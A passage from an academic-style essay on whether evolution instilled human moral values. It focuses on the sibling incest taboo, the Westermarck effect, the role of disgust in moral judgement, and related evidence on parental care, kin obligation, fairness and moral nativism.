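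**The unity of the household.** Shor and Simchai argue that people in a small, close-knit group they didn't choose suppress attraction to each other, or forbid relationships, because an affair could split the group and a rejection would be embarrassing for years. Cofnas points out that this would lead to a rule about close-knit groups, whereas the taboo covers siblings who have quarrelled or moved away. But Sesardic's reply also applies here. If people can translate "someone I grew up with" into "my sister", they can do the same with "someone in my household". Cofnas thinks concern for unity may help keep the taboo strong, even if it didn't start it.

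Lévi-Strauss's view that the taboo binds families together through marriage goes back to the anthropologist Edward Tylor. On this view, early families had to choose between "marrying-out or being killed out". This alliance theory can explain why the taboo covers siblings raised apart, because parents lose an alliance if their daughter marries her brother, wherever he grew up. It explains a ban on sibling marriage better than a ban on sibling sex, since an affair with her brother need not stop the daughter from marrying a neighbour later. Lévi-Strauss believed the taboo was essential to human society, which cannot be true if some societies did without it. A prediction that Thornhill derived from the alliance theory also failed in her sample.

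**Success of the group.** Groups with a sibling taboo may have grown or spread at the expense of others, whatever their members thought the taboo was for. This account can explain why the rule is about siblings even if nobody understood its benefit. Joseph Henrich and others have argued that the Church's ban on cousin marriage made Westerners more individualistic and readier to cooperate with strangers, effects the Church could not have planned. But the account assumes that some groups already had the rule, so it doesn't explain where the rule came from. Zoroastrians also practised sibling marriage for a long time, which suggests that any disadvantage of allowing it did not ruin a group quickly.

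No single explanation accounts for the pattern in the last row of the table, and the ban on in-laws probably needs a separate explanation, such as Thornhill's. Different societies may well have reached similar rules for different reasons.

### What evolution would have contributed

If Sesardic's story is true, evolution did instil the taboo, though less of it than writers such as E. O. Wilson have claimed. Selection produced an aversion to childhood companions, and people made it a rule about siblings because that was the category they used. The same aversion might have become a rule about people who had shared a hearth if everyone had used that category instead. Selection would explain why a prohibition of roughly this kind exists, but its exact terms would come from language and custom.

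On the harm theory, inbreeding depression produced the aversion and the taboo separately. The deaths of inbred children selected for the aversion over many generations, while people who remembered similar deaths made the rule. The feeling and the rule would resemble each other because they have a common cause. The aversion would even have delayed the discovery that inbreeding is harmful, by keeping cases rare. Evolution would have contributed to the value through general traits, such as an ability to notice causes and a concern for children.

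If people adopted the taboo because it kept families together and won them allies, evolution's role was even more general, since they needed only to care about their families and see that allies are useful. If the taboo spread because groups with it did better, selection did shape the value, but it acted on customs that children learned from their elders, and the genes for the aversion may have played no part.

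Even if the aversion isn't the source of the rule, it could make the rule easier to keep. A ban on sex with siblings forbids something most people don't want to do, so it meets little resistance and takes little effort to enforce. A society that adopted it for any of these reasons would find it easier to keep than a ban on adultery. This is a smaller role than Westermarck had in mind. It doesn't require the content of the aversion to match the content of the rule, and it is compatible with the evidence from Egypt.

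## Why a personal aversion would become a moral judgement of others

Even if people come to think of their aversion as an aversion to sex with siblings, this leaves Arthur Wolf's moralization problem, which is to explain why they would also condemn incest by others. A man who recoils at the thought of sex with his own sister has no obvious reason to mind what his neighbour does, just as people who hate liver rarely want to ban it.

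Cofnas argues that the problem is quite general, since a strong and common desire can even lead to a rule *against* acting on it. People want to favour their relatives, yet many societies have norms against some kinds of nepotism. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, these include all nomadic forager societies. So we can't predict a rule just from knowing that a feeling is widespread.

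Westermarck's answer was that people can experience other people's acts as if they were their own, and that aversions most people share "readily lead to moral disapproval". Cofnas calls this the vicarious disgust hypothesis and separates two claims in it:

- *The empathy claim.* When people think about incest between others, they feel some of the disgust they would feel at committing it themselves.
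- *The condemnation claim.* People who feel disgusted by an act come to judge it wrong, even if they would otherwise have thought it morally neutral.

A personal aversion and a moral judgement could each exist without the other. For example, a woman might squirm on hearing what the couple next door does and still consider it none of her business.

### Disgust at what other people do

Fessler and Navarrete call the process behind the empathy claim "egocentric empathy" because people imagine another person's act but keep their own reaction to it. For example, someone who watches a baby happily eat faeces feels disgust, even though the baby doesn't.

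If this happens with incest, people who grew up with an opposite-sex sibling should react more strongly than people who didn't to incest between people they don't know. Two research groups independently tested this prediction on Californian students.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, asked 186 students to rank 19 acts from least to most wrong. The acts included sex and marriage between a brother and sister, child molestation, smoking cannabis and a husband killing his wife. Among the 112 students with an opposite-sex sibling, those who had lived with that sibling for longer before the age of 18 tended to rank sibling incest as more wrong. The correlation was 0.29 overall, 0.40 for men with sisters and 0.23 for women with brothers. Students who had lived with their opposite-sex siblings ranked incest about two places worse than those who never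 had (11.5 against 9.4).

As in their 2007 survey, Lieberman and colleagues found no sign that strict families explained the result. Years spent with a *same-sex* sibling were uncorrelated with the ranking (0.01), and students' beliefs about their parents' sexual attitudes predicted it only weakly. Among 13 students whose opposite-sex siblings were all step or adoptive, the correlation between years together and the ranking was 0.61, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.87.

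Fessler and Navarrete gave 233 students a story about a brother and sister who share a home to save money, begin a sexual relationship and pose as husband and wife. The neighbours find out, and the police arrest the couple. The students rated their disgust and how comfortable they would be living near or working with the pair, then proposed a jail sentence and a fine. The researchers combined these answers into one score for how negatively each student reacted. Women with a brother scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than women without one, and men with a sister scored 0.31 higher than men without one.

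These effects are modest, and Lespiau and Kaminski did not find them in their French sample. Women's moral judgements there, like their disgust, depended on years spent with a sister but not with a brother. The researchers suggest that this is because people empathise more readily with someone of their own sex. That may be true, but it would not explain why years with a same-sex sibling made no difference in California.

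The Californian researchers also disagreed about how much culture contributes. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that one system produces moral feelings about incest and another handles culturally transmitted values. Fessler and Navarrete objected that students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings still ranked incest near the middle of a list that included murder. If culture contributed nothing, these students should have been indifferent. In Fessler and Navarrete's own study, general attitudes to sex, crime and punishment were the strongest predictor of the score. A difference of one standard deviation in these attitudes went with a difference of about half a standard deviation in the score.

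Their objection seems right. Both studies explain why some students condemn incest more than others do, but they can't explain why nearly everyone condemns it, because the whole sample grew up under the taboo.

Even the differences between students have another possible explanation. Parents with both a son and a daughter may teach the taboo more carefully, since only their children could break it. Fessler and Navarrete reply that such parents should worry more about their sons, whereas the effect was, if anything, larger in daughters. This reply is weak because the difference between the sexes wasn't significant. A student with a sister can also picture her while reading the story. That would fit the empathy claim, but the student's disgust at picturing her could come from the taboo as easily as from a shared childhood.

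### Why anyone would have such a reaction

Interfering in a neighbour's love life is risky, so we would expect selection to discourage it unless it brought some benefit. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that most of the people our ancestors could influence were relatives, in which case opposing their incest would have protected the family. In *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila similarly point out that an unhealthy inbred child is a loss to the couple's relatives as well as to the couple.

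Fessler and Navarrete are not persuaded. If the mind can tell close kin from distant kin and strangers, as the kinship index theory says, it should be able to limit its concern to close kin. But the students were judging fictional people, who were not their kin.

Lieberman and colleagues also suggest that the reaction might be a by-product of empathy, and Fessler and Navarrete prefer this idea. They think disgust and fear spread from person to person more easily than other emotions do. A spectator may be afraid for a fearless lion tamer, but probably won't feel sad for a colleague who cheerfully accepts being fired. Their explanation is that a person who handles rotting meat or attracts a predator endangers everyone nearby, so people often benefited from intervening. On their account, disgust at incest evolved later from disgust at sources of infection and kept the tendency to spread. This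 is plausible and would explain concern about strangers, but the student surveys don't test it, because the results would have been the same if people empathised with every emotion equally.

### Whether disgust makes an act seem wrong

In 2005, the psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "often" or "take". The participants then read about a student council representative who chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. Those whose version contained their disgust word rated his behaviour 14.0 on average on a 100-point scale of wrongness, compared with 2.7 for the others.

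Many psychologists cite this as evidence that disgust can make people judge an innocent act to be wrong. The philosopher Joshua May replied that a rating of 14 out of 100 still seems to be a judgement that the act is not wrong. But 14 is an average, and it would also be about 14 if one person in six had given a rating of 70 and the rest had given 3. In that case, disgust would have led a minority to condemn the act. We cannot tell from the two averages whether this happened.

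Most later experiments have tested whether disgust amplifies condemnation of acts that people already consider wrong. In *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled 50 published and unpublished studies of incidental disgust, which is disgust caused by something unrelated to the act, such as a bad smell. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than one from the comparison group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if disgust had no effect. The effect disappeared (−0.01) when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

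Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues replied that the analysis had confirmed most of their findings and that Landy and Goodwin had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. According to Cofnas, they accept that the effect is small and usually limited to certain people, such as those who are easily disgusted. An effect confined to a minority would look smaller when averaged over everyone. But the condemnation claim requires disgust to make neutral acts seem wrong, not just to make bad acts seem slightly worse.

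A large replication gave evidence against even the amplification effect. In a 2011 experiment with 57 people, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz found that those who drank something bitter judged the behaviour in six short stories more harshly. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories, giving each participant a bitter, sweet or neutral drink. Every laboratory's estimate was smaller than the original effect, some were in the opposite direction, and all the 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero. In the combined data, participants given the bitter drink judged more harshly than those given the neutral one, but not more harshly than those given the sweet one, though disgust should have produced both differences.

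Westermarck could object that none of these experiments tests his theory. He was writing about disgust at the act itself, and a bitter drink gives people no reason to think worse of a thief. That is fair, so the failed replications count against the condemnation claim only indirectly. Everyday examples are more relevant. Most people find it disgusting to eat pig brains, or to pick one's nose in private, without thinking either immoral. So disgust at an act isn't enough to make people condemn it, and anyone who defends the condemnation claim for incest has to explain why sexual disgust is different.

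### The kibbutz survey

Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel tried to trace the whole path from a shared childhood to a moral judgement. They chose the kibbutzim because they believed no norm there forbade sex between peers, so any disapproval of it should come from personal aversion. Across two studies, they surveyed 49 people who had grown up in the communal system. Participants rated how appealing or disgusting it would be to kiss or have sex with each opposite-sex peer, and the researchers added up each person's ratings.

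In Study 1, participants read about secret, enjoyable sex with no chance of pregnancy, either between siblings or between peers. They rated how wrong it would be for the couple to begin a relationship or to marry. The number of years participants had lived with opposite-sex peers did not significantly affect how they judged a relationship between peers.

In Study 2, they ranked ten acts, with 1 as the worst. Cofnas gives these averages:

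| Act | Average rank (1 = most wrong) |
|---|---|
| A brother and sister having sex | 3.76 |
| Speeding on the highway | 6.66 |
| Two kibbutz classmates having sex | 8.86 |
| Converting to another religion | 9.00 |

Here, people who had lived with their peers for longer did rank sex between classmates as somewhat more wrong (the correlation between years and rank was −0.34). The link disappeared when Lieberman and Lobel held people's own aversion to their peers constant, as it should if aversion explained it. Years with peers did not predict the ranking of the other acts, including sibling incest, so people with longer stays probably weren't just stricter in general. Lieberman and Lobel concluded that personal aversions shape people's moral attitudes to others, as Westermarck had said.

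Cofnas finds no sign in the same numbers that anyone thought sex between classmates was immoral. On average, people considered it less wrong than speeding and ranked it 5.1 places below sex between siblings.

Cofnas has the better reading here, partly because of how rankings work. Someone who sees nothing wrong with changing religion or with sex between classmates must still rank one above the other. The effect was also small. The ranks had a standard deviation of 1.55, so a one standard deviation difference in years together went with a shift of about half a place (0.34 × 1.55 = 0.53). A slight distaste could produce a shift that small without anyone condemning the act.

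Westermarck's defenders can reply that the aversion to peers was mild at most, and that a mild aversion should produce only mild disapproval. That would explain why sex between classmates ranked low, but not the harsh judgement of siblings who had grown up in separate children's houses. Lieberman and Lobel suspected that people exaggerated their disgust about real siblings to seem normal. But if people have to show disgust to seem normal, there must be a strong norm that doesn't depend on their own aversion.

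Shor adds two problems. First, the expected link between years together and lower attraction appeared only in men, while women found a male peer more appealing the longer they had lived with him. Second, many kibbutzim discouraged relationships between peers, so people who stayed longer also had longer to absorb that norm.

### Condemnation without reasons

Haidt's best-known argument for the condemnation claim is a story about two siblings, Julie and Mark, who decide it would be fun to make love while on holiday in France. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it, agree not to do it again, and keep it a secret that brings them closer. Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy wrote the story to rule out every harm people usually cite when they condemn incest.

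In interviews published in 2000, only 20 per cent of participants said at first that what the siblings did was all right. An interviewer then argued with the others. If they mentioned birth defects, he pointed to the contraception, and if they mentioned emotional damage, he reminded them that there had been none. By the end, 32 per cent said it was all right. The rest still condemned it, many of them saying they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*. He thinks people feel a flash of revulsion, judge the act wrong because of it, and only then look for reasons. If he is right, disgust can sustain a moral judgement on its own.

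In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that most participants did not believe the story. People judge fiction partly by what they know of the world, and they know that sex between siblings tends to damage families. Telling people to disregard a belief doesn't remove it. In an experiment from 1980, people read case studies suggesting that risk-takers make better (or worse) firefighters, then learned that the evidence was worthless, but still believed in the link almost as firmly. Haidt's participants may have dropped the subject of harm only because the interviewer kept overruling them and it seemed rude to insist.

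They may also have had reasons unrelated to harm in this particular case. Someone might think it irresponsible to take such a risk, even if it turned out well. Another person might believe that a rule against incest protects families only if nobody makes exceptions. If an interviewer accepts only actual harm as a reason, both people will seem to have no reasons.

In three studies, Royzman, Kim and Leeman found that participants tended not to believe the siblings' actions were harmless. The researchers could manoeuvre participants into showing all the signs of dumbfounding, but participants took this back afterwards. When the researchers accounted for participants' moral standards and beliefs about harm, the estimated number who were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero.

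Haidt could answer that disgust at an act leads people to believe it is harmful. According to the blog Exploring the Problem Space, the psychologists Gray and Pratt disagree and hold that people see the harm immediately rather than inventing it later. An earlier study by Royzman and colleagues also counts against Haidt's answer. People who were easily disgusted in general were no more likely than others to condemn Julie and Mark, but people who saw harm in the act were more likely to. The study doesn't rule out his answer, however, because being easily disgusted by, say, mould is not the same as being disgusted by incest. At the least, the story no longer shows that people condemn incest without reasons.

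It is also unclear how *moral* the condemnation is. Psychologists often distinguish breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to work, from moral wrongs, such as theft, which people think would be wrong even if society allowed them. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, describe a 1991 study by Elliot Turiel and colleagues in which most participants thought consensual incest should be legal, both in the United States (53 per cent) and in another country (68 per cent). Even devout Catholic students tended not to regard it as wrong in a society that permitted it, and participants often justified their disapproval by appealing to custom.

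Royzman, Landy and Goodwin surveyed American adults and found that those who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were less likely to judge that intimacy between adult siblings would be wrong even if social norms allowed it. Puzzle scores made no such difference to judgements of theft or fraud. If aversion alone produced the judgement about siblings, it would be odd for it to depend on what society allows. That dependence is easier to understand if people learned a rule or can set their disgust aside when they think about it.

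### Comparing whole societies

If shared aversions turn into prohibitions, societies in which relatives grow up close together should forbid more marriages between relatives. The anthropologist Melvin Ember tested this on cousin marriage in 717 cultures, in a 1975 study that Fessler and Navarrete summarise. Communities whose members marry each other tended to forbid cousin marriage, and cousins there usually grow up near each other. Communities with no preference for marrying inside or outside the community forbade it less often, as Ember expected. He also expected communities whose members marry outsiders to forbid it least, because most cousins there grow up apart, but this prediction failed.

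Robin Fox had made almost the opposite prediction about siblings in 1962. He reasoned that brothers and sisters who are close as children will avoid each other sexually without being told, so only societies that separate them need strict rules for adults. He found this pattern in six cultures. A later comparison of four cultures found the same pattern, and Quinn's unpublished study of 38 had also found stricter rules where children were kept apart. But Quinn noted that the separation usually began between the ages of five and eight, probably too late to prevent an aversion from forming. She also found that societies with more sex play between boys and girls had stricter rules for adults, which contradicts Fox's reasoning.

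The Westermarck effect is supposed to lead to more prohibition among cousins and less among siblings. These predictions are not strictly inconsistent, because a ban on marrying cousins differs in kind from a rule that keeps adult brothers and sisters apart. But a theory that can accommodate either result gets little support from whichever one is found.

### Routes that need less from disgust

Perhaps an aversion can influence a rule without first becoming a moral judgement in each person's mind. A ban on sex between siblings is easy to keep because few people want to break it, and that could also make it easier to adopt. Suppose a camp has 30 adults, and 28 of them have no wish to sleep with a sibling. Each of the 28 gains 1 unit from a ban, because they find the subject unpleasant or worry about their own children. The other two do want to, and would each lose 20 units. The ban would win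 a vote by 28 to 2, even though it does more harm than good in total (40 units against 28).

On this account, a faint distaste for other people's incest would be enough to lead to a ban, so the weak effects in the student surveys matter less. The moral judgement could come a generation later, when children learn the ban as a fact about right and wrong.

Something similar may happen with other sexual rules. Asao et al. (2022) note that legal codes around the world invariably regulate sexual conduct, and that same-sex sexual behaviour was a criminal offence in 69 countries in 2020. Presumably most people in those countries give up nothing by supporting such laws. That makes a ban easy to support, but it doesn't give people a reason to want one. If it did, there would be laws against eating pig brains, which most people don't want to eat anyway. Every legal code also forbids things that many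 people are tempted to do, such as stealing, so people don't only support bans that take nothing from them.

Disputes could give people a motive to condemn others for sibling sex. Some psychologists think moral rules help bystanders agree on whom to support in a quarrel. Suppose a woman's husband discovers that she is sleeping with her brother. If everyone backs their own friends and relatives, the camp may split into two equal sides and fight. If everyone knows a rule against sibling sex, they can all take the husband's side, whatever their loyalties. Many rules could coordinate people in this way, but people will prefer one that is unlikely ever to be used against them. Somebody with no desire for their own siblings can safely support a rule against sibling sex.

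This explanation would account for why people condemn incest by people they don't know, and why they may still condemn it after someone has rebutted the claim that it does harm. It doesn't depend on the empathy claim or the condemnation claim. The student surveys can't test it, because the students answered anonymously and weren't settling a dispute. A better test would be whether people condemn incest more strongly when they expect others to join them than when they expect to be the only ones condemning it.

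## Whether other moral dispositions follow the same pattern

The two tests of whether incest avoidance is indirect also apply to other moral dispositions. If selection instilled a disposition indirectly, people should feel it when the cue is present without the evolutionary benefit, and should not feel it when the benefit is available without the cue.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that organisms' values in general work through stand-ins of this kind. He borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's term *vicarious selector* for an internal mechanism that selects among behaviours before natural selection can. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. His argument is conceptual and adds no new data, so particular dispositions are worth checking. The table shows what the two tests predict for three of them.

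| Disposition | Outcome selected for | Proposed cue or reward | Felt although the benefit is missing | Not felt although the benefit is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for infants | Survival of one's own children | A baby's face and cry, the pleasure of holding it | Adopted babies, puppies | One's own child, if one has never met it |
| Obligation to family | Survival of relatives who share one's genes | Growing up together | A classmate from childhood | A cousin one barely knows |
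| Fairness and punishing cheats | Gains from repeated exchange | Familiar faces, being watched, a visible cheat | Strangers one will never meet again | A faceless partner one deals with for years |

### Care for infants

In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features make adults want to look after a creature, including a large head, a high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks. In 2009, Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features. Adults rated the exaggerated faces as cuter and said they felt more inclined to care for those babies. This is decent evidence that the features affect people, but rating a photograph is very different from doing the work of caring for a baby. The adults had also seen many babies before, so the study can't show that the response is unlearned.

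Misfiring parental care seems to explain only part of why people keep pets. People feed puppies, cuddle them and talk to them in the voice they use for babies, none of which helps their own children to survive. But people also keep dogs for company and protection, and some keep snakes, which don't look like babies. Nor does a baby-like face settle how people think they ought to treat an animal. Lambs have big eyes, and many people eat them. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, remark that the line between animals we love and animals we eat is far from obvious, and that on a farm the same creature may be both.

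Adoption is better evidence that evolution instils parental love indirectly. Adoptive parents know that the child isn't related to them, and many love it as much as any parent could. That would be odd if their goal were to leave descendants. But adoption doesn't show that the baby's face is the cue for this love. Most of these couples wanted a child before they saw the one they adopted, and some adopt children of eight or nine. Daily care may create the bond whatever the child looks like. The captive primates that foster unfamiliar infants fit either explanation.

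Sperm donors are a rough version of the second test. A donor with twenty children is a great success by the standards of natural selection, yet men don't pay clinics to let them donate. Most donors seem content never to meet the children, although clinics and the law also expect nothing more of them. But some become curious about their children despite having had no contact with them. Knowing that a child is "mine" can evidently produce some feeling without any of the usual cues, perhaps because people have learned to attach the feeling to the category.

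### Obligation to family

Feelings towards relatives seem to depend on cues, as the surveys of sibling altruism suggested. It is less clear whether selection also shaped people's *judgements* about what they owe their families.

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection influenced human values. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she lists six judgements that people in most cultures accept, including that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, that we should treat well those who have treated us well, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish someone. She then imagines their opposites, such as a greater obligation to strangers' children. Creatures who lived by the opposites would have left few descendants, so she takes people's acceptance of the original six as evidence of selection's influence.

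She doesn't think people inherit such judgements directly. Whether someone accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends more on upbringing than on genes. What selection could act on was a *basic evaluative tendency*, which is an unreflective pull to treat one thing as calling for another. A bird feels some such pull to feed its chicks. Language and reflection came much later, and people then endorsed, revised or rejected the tendencies they already had. So selection shaped the tendencies directly and the judgements indirectly. If humans had evolved like lions, whose females soon mate with a male that has killed their cubs, human morality would be different in roughly corresponding ways. (Street says that her evolutionary story is speculative in its details, and she presents her conclusions as conditional on it.)

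Cofnas objects that the tendency and the judgement have different contents, which raises the moralization problem and the representation problem again. A parental instinct disposes a woman to favour her own children. If she cares what other people do, the instinct should make her want them to favour her children over their own. But the norm is that everyone should favour their own children, which doesn't help hers. The norm also depends on kinship, while the instinct responds to cues such as growing up together. Under the norm, a man may owe more to a cousin he barely knows than to a classmate he grew up with, although the classmate arouses far more of the feeling that selection supposedly gave him for kin.

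An experiment on moral dilemmas supports Cofnas's point that people's feelings about kin can differ from their moral judgements. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe it in a comment published with *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019). People said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but they judged the two acts equally wrong.

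However, a wish to favour one's own children could plausibly lead to a norm that all parents should favour theirs. Suppose ten families have to agree on a rule. Each family would most like everyone to favour that family's children, but no other family would vote for this. The best rule that any family can get the others to accept is one that lets all parents put their own children first. This explains why people *allow* parents to be partial. They may also *require* it because neighbours end up feeding a neglected child. On this account, selection gave parents the wish to favour their own children, and bargaining between them produced the norm.

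Street's comparison with the opposite judgements is weaker evidence than it looks, because cultural selection would remove those judgements as surely as natural selection would. A society whose members rewarded deliberate harm and neglected their children would collapse whether the cause was their genes or their customs. Her more modest claim, that a very different human nature would have produced a very different morality, is probably true, but we can infer little from it about any particular norm.

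### Fairness and the punishment of cheats

Biologists usually explain fairness between unrelated people by repeated exchange. Suppose that a favour costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver, and that after each exchange of favours the two meet again with probability *w*. If both always return favours, each gains *b* − *c* per meeting, which adds up on average to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). Someone who accepts a favour and gives nothing back gains *b* once and then loses the partner. Returning favours pays when

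(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

If a favour benefits the recipient three times as much as it sets back the giver, reciprocity favours doing it only when the chance of meeting again is above one in three. That chance would have been close to one in a foraging camp. It is close to zero for a tourist tipping a waiter abroad, yet many tourists tip.

Many people also give to strangers in experiments such as the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and may give any part of it to an anonymous stranger. Their giving may not be an error of the kind that children's homes produce, even though it looks like a disposition to be fair that misfires when no future exchange is possible. In 2011, Andrew Delton and colleagues showed with computer simulations that selection can favour generosity even towards partners who will probably not return, because mistaking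 a lasting partner for a passing stranger is worse than the opposite mistake. People may also give because they have learned a norm of sharing, or because they want the experimenter to think well of them.

Researchers have had little success finding the exact cue. Being watched is an obvious candidate, since a witness can affect a person's reputation. Some early experiments found that even a picture of eyes made people more generous, which would have shown people responding to the cue when no one was watching. But two meta-analyses published in 2017 by Stephanie Northover and colleagues found no overall effect on generosity.

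The evidence about detecting cheats is stronger but disputed. When people are told that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and asked whom they need to check among a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old man and a 16-year-old boy, most correctly choose the beer drinker and the boy. Most get the same puzzle wrong when it is about letters and numbers. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that the mind has a specialised mechanism for noticing people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. According to *Is Morality a Gadget?* (Heyes, 2019), this became the leading example of an innate psychological module. But adults have far more experience with rules about who may have what than with rules about letters and numbers, which might explain the difference instead.

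People also punish cheats when doing so leaves them worse off and they have no prospect of gaining from it later. The economist Herbert Gintis suggests that hunting weapons made such punishment less risky, because any man with a spear could kill any other, if necessary while he slept, and a group could deal with a bully with little danger to each member. Selection could then have favoured people whose anger made them punish cheats without calculating whether it would do any good. People still get angry when they can't deter anyone, as when a driver shouts at a car that is already disappearing round the corner. Anger of this sort passes the first test, though we can't tell from it whether the original benefit was deterrence, reputation or something else.

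The second test would be to look at repeated exchange without face-to-face contact. People who would never cheat a shopkeeper sometimes exaggerate an insurance claim against a company they have dealt with for twenty years. That fits the prediction, but they may also do it because a large company can bear the loss more easily and is less likely to notice.

People who share a concern for fairness can still disagree about which division is fair. Smith and Kurzban describe a game in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who had worked more considered it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the player who had worked less considered equal shares fairer.

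### Whether people are born with a moral sense

Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues hold that genes provide a "first draft" of moral development, which experience then revises. They think this draft includes categories for evaluating conduct, such as care and harm, fairness and cheating, or purity and degradation. Like other *moral nativists*, who think that morality is at least partly innate, they accept that culture also shapes much of it. Their view would explain why the same few themes recur in moral systems that differ in detail.

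Nativists often appeal to how early moral behaviour appears. One-year-olds help strangers, and three-year-olds share a reward equally with a child who worked for it with them. Heyes replies that infants learn extremely fast, so early behaviour need not be unlearned. (The reverse also holds, since beards are innate and appear late.)

The most famous result comes from a 2007 study in which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies of six to ten months a red circle with googly eyes struggling up a hill. One shape then helped it to the top, and another pushed it back down. Afterwards, the babies tended to reach for the helper. Five years later, critics pointed out that the helper's scene ended with a bounce and the hinderer's with a collision, so the babies might have preferred the shape they associated with the bounce. Heyes reports that only 37 per cent of experiments by other researchers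 found the preference. In a study published in 2025, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues coordinated 37 laboratories and included 567 infants in their analysis. About 49 per cent of those who saw the social version chose the helper, as expected by chance. These findings don't refute nativism, but they remove the evidence that came closest to ruling out learning.

Heyes thinks that moral psychologists neglect *cultural learning*, in which children acquire knowledge that other people already have. West African children learn from adults how to remove the cyanide from bitter manioc, and a child who tried to work it out alone would probably die first. Morality could likewise be a product of cultural selection, which children pick up from adults' tone of voice and choice of words as well as from explicit teaching. Heyes admits that after a year of reading she did not know whether this is so. She also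 notes that most leading researchers on cultural evolution still assume that culture builds on innate social instincts, such as sympathy.

Prinz's more specific objection, in *Is Morality Innate?*, is that morality is a by-product of emotions and abilities that evolved for other purposes. He counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it by mechanisms dedicated to it. He compares morality to the behaviour of circus fleas, which toss a tiny ball to one another because the trainer has coated it with a chemical they avoid. They have an instinct to avoid the chemical, but none for ball games. In people, distress at another person's scream may have evolved because screams signal danger, and friendship makes people dislike seeing their friends hurt. Neither is a moral rule, but together with the need for a stable society they would lead people to make rules against harm.

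Prinz also doubts that there is a universal rule against harm that needs explaining. Among the Ilongot of Luzon in the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village. In some groups in highland New Guinea, homicide accounted for 20 to 35 per cent of recorded male deaths. Prinz says that every culture forbids harm except when it sees sufficient reason to allow it, and that such a rule is empty.

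That seems premature, because the victims in Prinz's examples are mostly enemies, wrongdoers and people from other villages, and a pattern in the exceptions gives the rule some content. Prinz can explain the pattern without an innate rule, since people often gain from harming outsiders and rarely from harming their companions. But the disagreement is then only about what produces the pattern.

Some positions lie between these. In *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, Kelly and Stich discuss a proposal that people have innate mechanisms for acquiring whatever norms their community has. The mechanisms would be specifically for norms, as nativists think, but the content of the norms could come entirely from culture. Rosas (2012) quotes a book in which Prinz himself allows that evolved tendencies are "flexible constraints within which morality emerges". These tendencies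 are too vague to act on until a culture makes them specific.

Evidence of misfires doesn't decide between these views, because a nativist and Prinz can both accept that selection works through cues and still disagree about whether any of the resulting mechanisms evolved for moral judgement. A better test would compare how easily children learn different norms. If they learned a rule about equal shares much faster than an equally simple rule about which foot to put first through a door, even though their parents had taught both equally, that would suggest a built-in bias.

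### What 60 societies approve of

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for moral universals in an archive of ethnographies covering 60 societies from all parts of the world. Their theory is that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, so people everywhere should approve of behaviour that solves them. They chose seven kinds of such behaviour and searched the archive for them, which produced 3,460 relevant paragraphs. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it described any of the seven as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs they had picked out.

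| Behaviour | Societies in which the records described it as good (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping kin | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

Of 962 moral evaluations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance. Other passages showed that the Chuuk also valued respect for property.

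The low figure for fairness may understate how many societies value it. The researchers counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise of sharing, which was common. Their initial agreement with the third reader about this category was also poor. They found more of the seven values in societies with longer records, so when a value is missing from a society's record, it is often because ethnographers didn't write it down.

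The count of 961 positive evaluations out of 962 is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because several categories included words that already imply approval, such as being a "loving mother". The property category also asked for respect towards one's own group "at least", so a society that admired raiding its neighbours' cattle need not have counted as an exception. A society that despised bravery or praised neglect of one's parents would still have shown up, and none did, which is good evidence against the view that morality can vary without limit. But the method could not measure how societies rank the seven values, and the rankings may differ greatly. Family seemed to come before the group in some of the records, and after it in others.

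The survey also provides very little evidence about sibling incest. Curry and colleagues expect people to approve of avoiding inbreeding, as part of family values, but the survey's family category covered only helping relatives and taking responsibility for them. Bloom doubts that cooperation can explain sexual morality at all, since people outraged by a man who has sex with a pig are not objecting to a failure to cooperate.

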